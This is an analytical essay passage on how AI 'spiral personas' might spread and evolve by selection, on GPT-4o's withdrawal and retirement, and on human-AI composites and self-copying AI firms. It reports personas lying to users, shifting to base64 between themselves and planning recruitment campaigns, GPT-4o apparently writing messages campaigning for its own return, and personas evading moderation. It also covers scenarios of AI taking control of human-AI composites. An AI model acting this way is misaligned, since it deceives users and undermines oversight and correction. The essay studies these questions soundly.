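How much selection can do depends on how many cases of a persona descend from earlier cases and how many arise separately. Suppose a quiet persona and a catchy one each arise spontaneously 100 times a month. Through posted texts, each quiet case leads to 0.1 further cases on average, and each catchy case to 0.2. Counting all descendants, 100 spontaneous cases become 111 for the quiet persona and 125 for the catchy one. The catchy persona spreads twice as well but ends up only about 12% more common, and its lead then stops growing. If the averages were 1.1 and 2.2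 instead, the catchy persona would outnumber the quiet one about a thousand to one after ten generations.

Improvements would also have little chance to build up. If each case led to an average of 0.2 further cases, 100,000 spontaneous cases would leave only about 32 descendants in the fifth generation.

Nobody has measured these averages for spiral personas, but CivAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what self-sustaining spread would require. About 30% of the personas led to a project. If only those cases passed the persona on, each project would have to produce more than three new cases on average for the personas to persist without others arising spontaneously. That seems like a lot for a forum with ten subscribers, though one widely read seed could make up for many that nobody used.

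Heredity is also uncertain. A commenter on Lopez's essay compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits little information, because the other protein could already misfold. If a seed only triggers a character that the model can already produce, differences between seeds may disappear in the next conversation. But another commenter, whose account of months in an altered state resembles a manic episode, condensed a persona into a short "sigil" and reported that it brought back the same persona in models from several companies, though reasoning models tended to drop it. One user's impression is weak evidence, but anyone could test the claim by giving the same seeds to several models and asking judges to match the resulting personas to the seeds.

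The personas could resemble one another without any copying if many models have similar dispositions. Anthropic found that copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted towards mystical themes, and sometimes spirals, when they talked to each other. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that Lopez produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the 2025 boom. It also describes Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved models away from their usual assistant character, while coding and writing had much less effect.

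Gemma cannot have learned the themes from the 2025 posts. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation, because it generally fails between models with different starting points. The themes could still share an older source in the training data. Some commenters traced them to published conversations with earlier models, including Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in 2023. If so, the pattern did pass through text, but that doesn't show that the seeds of 2025 competed with one another.

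### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* proposed a more specific alternative to Douglas's account, in which the behaviour comes from GPT-4o's weights. The commenter suggested that training had rewarded the model for vaguely spiritual writing because some users enjoyed it, and that the model would then steer suitable conversations in that direction. The seeds and secret codes would be incidental. The commenter's main evidence was that new cases seemed to stop forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone.

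OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. OpenAI had updated the model on March 27. On April 10 it let ChatGPT remember past chats. Users thought this had contributed, but the increase had already begun. The timing makes the March update the most likely cause. If so, the increase came mainly from a change OpenAI made to the host model, rather than from one seed outcompeting others.

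OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. Users mourned it and campaigned for its return, and an OpenAI employee remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for it back. OpenAI restored the model within days, but in January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model for good on February 13. According to OpenAI, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which would be about 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*), but OpenAI retired it anyway.

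The evidence that new cases then fell is suggestive but indirect. In September 2025, Lopez had the impression that the number of cases was still growing, but more slowly than before August. In March 2026, Lopez reported that about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting about the Spiral since the first withdrawal. According to The Verge, as relayed by TechRepublic, posts had dropped sharply by August 2026 following the final retirement, but about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active.

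Posts could have fallen because fewer people acquired a persona or because people who already had one lost interest. These figures can't distinguish the two because they don't count new cases. The tracked accounts belong to people whose cases began earlier, so they show only how long an attachment lasts. About half of them were active in both March and August, which suggests that few people on the list lost interest during those months.

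The first withdrawal of GPT-4o is also a poor experiment, because it lasted only a few days while the decline continued for months. Users suspected that the restored version was weaker. Some people recovered for other reasons, often because they caught the persona in a blatant lie.

Even so, GPT-4o probably mattered more for starting cases than for maintaining them. If the pattern had depended on that model alone, active accounts should have become rare after February 2026, but they did not. This suggests that other models can sustain a persona, or at least that users will keep posting about the Spiral without GPT-4o.

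Douglas warns in the essay that personas depend on models that companies update or replace within months, so lineages may either become able to run on almost any model or die out. In a reply to a reader, Douglas called it fortunate that OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off and that most of its devoted users lacked the skill to fine-tune an open model. If a model's weights were published, a persona could keep running on it because no company could withdraw it.

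### Messages that models and users can redesign

Unlike a tapeworm, which cannot plan how to reach its next host, a language model can write a message for a particular reader. Another commenter thought this undermined Douglas's predictions, because if a model can work out what will persuade people, it can improve a seed at once, without waiting for hundreds of worse seeds to fail.

Douglas replied that selection and planning can work together, as they do in human culture, where people passed on ways of preparing food that worked without knowing why. Douglas expects any one AI to search only a small part of the possibilities, with poorer feedback than repeated copying provides, but is "very unsure" about this. Selection may have a particular advantage over planning in getting past screening, because harmful patterns with well-meaning personas would still get through if developers learned to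 detect malicious personas.

CivAI describes an exchange that looks more like planning. Two personas switched to base64, a standard encoding that anyone can decode, and one message set out a publicity campaign of three posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium, with a first task for each recruit. A model could have adapted such a plan from marketing documents in its training data, so the plan need not have emerged by selection from a series of less successful ones. It is unknown whether the campaign recruited anyone.

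A reader of Lopez's essay objected that people who believe they have met a suffering mind may spread its message out of kindness. The reader argued that we can't predict which messages will spread without knowing what people believe and why they act on it. Selection can still operate here, since kindness can make one text more common than another. But the harm is hard to predict from the route alone, because a text that moves people to help could spread widely on every route, whether or not it harmed them.

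A separate difficulty is that a user can combine parts of several seeds in a minute. Suppose a successful seed has five features that work only together, and each copy keeps each feature with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes a substitute from another seed. Only 33% of copies keep all five features, so the seed has to be copied about three times, on average, to produce one intact copy. A single phrase that works on its own would survive far more easily. Selection might then favour particular phrases without ever producing strains suited to one route of transmission.

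Douglas accepts that mixing could make lineages less coherent but expects two things to limit mixing. Personas seem to do well when they have a strong sense of identity, which a persona assembled from several texts might lack. A persona that specialises in one route may also gain little from features that suit another route. Both are guesses, and the effect of mixing probably differs between seeds, which describe a general type of character, and spores, which preserve a particular one.

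### The test in late 2026

Douglas expected persona strains to diverge by transmission route within about a year. Some would keep long private relationships and others would burn out quickly, and different strains would suit Reddit and Discord. *Persona Parasitology* states that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. If single personas often used several routes, that would count against the parasite comparison.

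The published evidence does not settle the matter. Accounts from August and September 2026 still describe a single mixture of the Spiral, AI rights and a duty to spread the word, but they rely heavily on conversations from 2025. No one appears to have sorted later personas by route and compared the harm they do. Routes certainly mixed in 2025, when the same dyads ran forums, let their personas talk to each other and wrote manifestos for future training data. These cases came before the prediction, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether strains separated afterwards.

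Searching for cases by their imagery also skews the evidence. Douglas predicted that useful habits such as seeking continuity, arguing for AI rights and spreading seeds would persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols would drift or disappear. A researcher who searches for "the Spiral" will miss any personas that kept the habits but lost the symbols, which would make the phenomenon look more uniform and rarer than it was. A fairer survey would search AI-written posts for the habits, whatever the imagery.

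Selection also had only about 40 weeks to act, from mid-February to the end of November. If a persona took two weeks to produce the next one, that would allow 20 generations. To go from 1% to 99% of the population in that time, a variant would have to leave about 58% more copies than its rivals each generation. With three days per generation, an advantage of about 10% would be enough. The training-data route is far slower, because each generation requires a company to train a new model. Douglas acknowledges that a small, scattered population might not have had time to separate into strains, but adds that parasitology would then be little use for predicting what happens next.

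Douglas also expected that attempts to suppress personas would produce subtler ones within months. Lopez had already found hidden codes in mid-2025, and when moderators removed AI-written posts, users founded their own forums. This response was quick, but it came from users' decisions and did not require less evasive personas to die out first. In May 2026, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-relevant context to help it detect risks that build up over time. Showing that evasive personas then spread by selection would require evidence that they existed before the change and left more copies after it.

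The last prediction, and the one Douglas was least sure of, was that quiet, mildly harmful cases would become more common, severe ones would continue, and there would be fewer in between. It is also the hardest to check from public posts, because someone in a mild private relationship has little reason to announce it, while a severe case may end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Public cases could therefore look increasingly severe even if most personas were becoming harmless.

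## AI systems handed down in families and firms

Users don't pass personas on to their children, but in a 2023 paper the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey imagines a society where everyone must have an AI device and parents must copy the contents of their devices to the one they give each child. A child would inherit the parents' genes and also an AI that the parents had shaped through years of use. Each composite of a person and an AI would descend from an earlier one, so human and AI would share one line of descent.

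Devices cannot reproduce on their own, but under this rule every human birth triggers the copying. Rainey calls such an arrangement a scaffold. It supplies reproduction and inheritance to things that can't yet provide their own.

Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested a scaffold on bacteria for Rainey's paper. They put equal numbers of two strains, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green, into 60 small wells, so every well looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and started two new ones from each of the other 30, using samples of about 100 cells. Green cells grew slightly faster than red ones. When they chose the surviving communities at random, every well was green after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixture lasted. Selection on pairs can therefore restrain a partner that would otherwise crowd out the other.

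The experimenters selected the bacteria for yellow, whereas under Rainey's rule the composites with the most children would become common. In the formula W(x) = v·F(x) + h(x), inheritance is perfect (v = 1) and there is no spread between strangers (h = 0), so selection favours an AI that doesn't reduce the number of children its user has. It would more strongly favour an AI that persuaded its user to have a fourth child, whether or not the family was better off.

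Much would also depend on which parent passes on the AI. Rainey expects inheritance from one parent to work better than from both, because mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, would probably come into conflict if children got them from both parents. AI systems could conflict in the same way. Suppose couples have two children on average, and a variant of the software always displaces the other parent's AI when the two merge. Even if this variant cuts the number of children its users have by 30%, each user leaves 1.4 children who carry it, so it spreads. If only mothers pass on AI, a mother with the variant leaves 1.4 children but only 0.7 daughters, so the variant dies out. However, a mothers-only rule would leave sons as exposed to harm as the sons of *Wolbachia*'s hosts.

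### Selection on the pair

Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, took the idea further in a 2025 opinion article in PNAS. They argue that growing interdependence could make humans and AI a single unit on which selection acts (article opening, reprinted in Bownds 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Their main example is a worldwide AI system that does not replicate but advises people, learns from them and adjusts its own code. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career. They imagine a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI is the hub for information.

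If everyone uses the same AI, human-AI pairs differ only in the human. If people who follow the AI's advice have more children than people who ignore it, and the tendency to follow it runs in families, later generations will be more inclined to follow the advice. But this selection will not have changed the AI or improved its advice.

Bownds reads the article as suggesting that competition between cultures could become competition between culture-AI combinations. Different cultures might well use different AI systems, which would give selection some variation among those systems to act on. But a culture that absorbs its neighbours grows without producing offspring. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg themselves think it is hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive.

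### Three routes, and where today's models fall

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) distinguishes three ways humans and AI might come to evolve together. "Autogenic" describes a new part that a lineage produces from within itself, as people have produced AI.

| Route | How the AI continues | What selection acts on | Does it have a transmission mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Persistence | Developers retrain and update one system | Mainly people, whose success comes to depend on the AI | No |
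| 2. Independent lineages | AI systems leave varied descendants of their own | AI lineages, and composites if the partners stay together | Yes, vertical or horizontal |
| 3. Inheritance | Parents pass AI to their children | Composites | Yes, vertical |

Rainey writes that current language models "broadly fit" the first route. They change through retraining and updates and accumulate information from users, but do not reproduce independently. A family may consult the same chatbot every day for years without passing a version of it to anyone. Vertical transmission favours mildness, but such use is not vertical transmission, so Rainey's work gives no reason to expect AI to become kinder through this kind of closeness to people.

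The classification fits a company's chatbot service better than models that people download, fine-tune and publish again. Those models have parents and offspring, although people do the copying. People also do the copying in Rainey's third route, so human help can't rule the models out. But the models lack a connection to human descent, because the person who fine-tunes a model usually publishes it for strangers.

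Rainey describes a borderline case of the first route, in which institutions allow people to reproduce only together with particular AI systems. If a country had two approved systems, and children had to use the one their parents used, the system whose users had more children would gain users in every generation. The evolving population would be people with their assigned AI, and neither system would need to reproduce.

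In the second route, AI lineages could develop interests that conflict with those of their human partners. Rainey expects that people would need to police them, punish them or choose among them, as many hosts do with symbionts. This conflict could arise even though people created AI. Rainey's closest biological parallel is contagious cancer. Most tumours die with the animal they grew from, but a few in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have gained the ability to infect other animals and have survived for many generations as parasites of the species that produced them.

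According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey sets out the conditions under which biologists could recognise that humans and AI had merged in any of these ways, but he does not predict that they will.

### Fifteen models to a generation

Inherited AI would best meet the conditions of a transmission-mode argument, but it would evolve at the pace of human reproduction. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (2023) estimates from patterns of mutation that the average generation lasted 26.9 years. In the earlier symbiont example, a mild strain took 54 generations to replace a harsh one, which would be about 1,450 years in human families. If only mothers passed on the AI, it would take about 1,250 years, because mothers were younger than fathers on average. Removing the milder kind of exploitation, which took 924 generations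 in the model, would take almost 25,000 years.

Stronger selection would be faster, but still too slow. For a helpful AI to spread from 1% to 99% of families in four generations, or a little over a century, its users would need to have ten times as many children as everyone else in each generation.

Rainey suggested in 2023 that selection on human-AI partnerships could rapidly make people dependent on their AI. The bacterial experiment he cites ran 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations take about 940 years. People may become dependent on AI within months through habit, but that doesn't require some families to have more children than others.

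AI products change far too quickly for this kind of selection. GPT-4o lasted 21 months from release to final retirement. At that rate, a family would go through about 15 models in one human generation and 830 in 54. Whether anything could evolve over that time depends on what the children inherit.

| What the child receives | How much it could differ between families | What happens when the company replaces the model |
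|---|---|---|
| Weights | A lot, if each family trains its own version | The family's version is lost unless the family runs it privately |
| Stored memories | A lot | They may carry over, but the new model may use them differently |
| Settings | A little | Some carry over and others disappear |
| A subscription | Hardly at all | The child gets whatever the company now sells |

Rainey points out that parents already pass on devices and apps, or set up a child's device with their own data, subscriptions and configurations. These are real forms of inheritance, but a subscription determines almost nothing about how the AI will behave. Two children who inherit subscriptions to the same service will get the same model, however differently it behaved with their parents.

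Differences between families' assistants can survive central updates. If an update makes every assistant less pushy by the same amount, the differences in pushiness remain. Differences shrink when an update moves all the assistants towards a common design. If each new model preserves 90% of the differences, about a fifth will remain after 15 models, but if each preserves half, only about 1/33,000 will remain.

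Stored memories might outlast the model, much as spores allowed users to restore a persona on another company's model. But a note that a parent worried about money could lead one model to discourage gambling and the next to recommend risky investments. Selection could hardly build on the note's effects if they changed with a new model every two years. A family could avoid the updates by keeping its own copy of the weights, but its children would then inherit an AI that was decades out of date.

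Rainey also worries that a state or a political or religious group could bias the AI that parents pass on towards its own goals. Such an update would reach large and small families alike, so differences in the number of children would not limit its spread.

In a draft of the 2026 article, Rainey called the example of the child's device "naive" and said it was meant to illustrate the principle that reliable transmission from parent to offspring is enough to make a composite heritable, whatever the device. The principle is sound, but nothing in the AI industry yet makes such transmission reliable.

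### Firms that found similar firms

Firms could reproduce much faster than families. Rainey notes in the 2026 article that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. AI could change this if a firm encoded its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision-making in a copyable system. The copy could start work elsewhere, recruit new people and run a firm like the first. If firms did this every six months, they would go through 54 generations in 27 years, about the length of one human generation.

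Rainey credits part of the idea to Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt explains that most organisations don't replicate regularly today because training people and transferring an organisation's structure take a lot of money and effort. AI agents could carry the structure and knowledge to a new firm, which would hire people only where it needed them. A firm that failed to earn enough could not replicate. Schönfeldt presents this as a preliminary theoretical analysis and does not report any firms that have replicated this way.

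A bookkeeping firm whose AI agents check every entry twice, for example, becomes a parent firm when someone copies the agents and their instructions to start another business. The new business is an offspring firm if it has its own money and customers, so that it can fail while its parent survives, and if it could become a parent in turn. Opening a branch office counts as growth of the original firm rather than reproduction.

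Variation is inherited if the descendants of a careful firm still check bookkeeping entries twice and the descendants of a careless rival don't, even when all of them use the same underlying model. Selection for checking also requires that it affect how many offspring firms a firm leaves. If owners copy the careful firm because its founder is famous, checking will spread even though it had no effect on how often the firm was copied.

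Software for the copying step already exists. Paperclip, an open-source program for managing teams of AI agents, lets users save a "company" as a set of text files. According to Paperclip's *Export & Import*, the files can include the company's goal, its projects, and each agent's role, instructions, skills and place in the hierarchy. They leave out passwords and access keys. Another user can load the files under a new name to start a similar company. Paperclip's GitHub page also offers pre-built company templates.

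This is good evidence that a firm's written routines can pass to a new firm almost unchanged, but much weaker evidence that firms reproduce. A "company" in Paperclip is a configuration of agents and may never have had a customer. The files contain no money, staff or reputation, and the new owner has to review the agents and switch on their scheduled activity. A template could also be copied many times because it looks impressive, even if every business that used it lost money. Evidence of selection would have to link how well working firms do to how many firms descend from them, and Paperclip's documentation has no such records.

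Paperclip also lets users add agents from a saved company to one that is already running. The same agents could spread vertically, when a successful firm founds another, or horizontally, when unrelated firms import them. Agents that ruined their firms would rarely spread vertically, but they could still spread horizontally as long as the importing firms didn't know about the damage.

A different obstacle is that a firm able to copy its best teams may have no reason to found another firm. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh quotes Gwern Branwen's explanation that excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who are hard to copy. Dwarkesh expects fully automated firms to overcome this, but also asks why such a firm would pay another one for work its own copies could do. Easy copying might then produce a few enormous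 firms instead of many generations of small ones. Dwarkesh is only 25% sure that the essay describes roughly how such firms will work.

Even if firms did reproduce, a new firm would copy its parent's AI but recruit its own employees, much as the tubeworm *Riftia* picks up new bacteria in each generation. Selection would favour AI that helped its firm found more firms. Such AI might treat employees well where they were scarce or needed to think for themselves, and wear them out where they were cheap to replace. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

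### The fate of the mitochondrion

Rainey's strongest warning is that shared reproduction can largely align two partners' interests and still leave one in control of the other. The complex cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The two partners leave descendants together, so their reproductive interests largely coincide. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now supplies energy under the nucleus's control.

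Rainey argues that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential to the composite they belong to but not in control of it. Selection on composites favours whichever arrangement leaves the most offspring, regardless of which partner came first or made the other. If an AI coordinates information and reproduction better than people do, composites in which it takes control may outcompete the rest.

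The mitochondrion's ancestor did extremely well by a Darwinian measure, since its descendants live in the cells of nearly every animal and plant, but people want more from their lives than descendants. If families that left every important decision to AI raised 2.1 children on average, and families that decided for themselves raised 2.0, selection would favour the first kind even if its members were miserable. With this 5% advantage, families that relied on AI would take 188 generations, or about 5,000 years, to grow from 1% to 99% of all families. Among firms that reproduced every six months, the same change would take 94 years.

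Hochberg is less worried about the loss of independence. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, he says that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. The cell as a whole did become more complex and stable, but that doesn't show that its parts benefited. Mitochondria have no welfare, as far as anyone knows, so we can't infer from their history how people would fare in the same position.

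The comparison also makes the loss of control look more certain than it is. A mitochondrion can't live outside its cell, but an employee can resign and a family can switch off its AI, unless dependence or the law prevents them. The rule Rainey imagined in 2023 would legally require everyone to have a device, so people would lose some autonomy before selection had acted.

A person who depends on an AI may still be in control. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) argues that a human and an AI could evolve as one unit without thinking as one. A driver may need a navigation system to find the way and still choose the destination. Shi wants people to keep the power to reject, reinterpret or delete what an AI has recorded for them. Selection on human-AI composites would preserve that power only if people who had it left more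 descendants, or firms that allowed it founded more firms.
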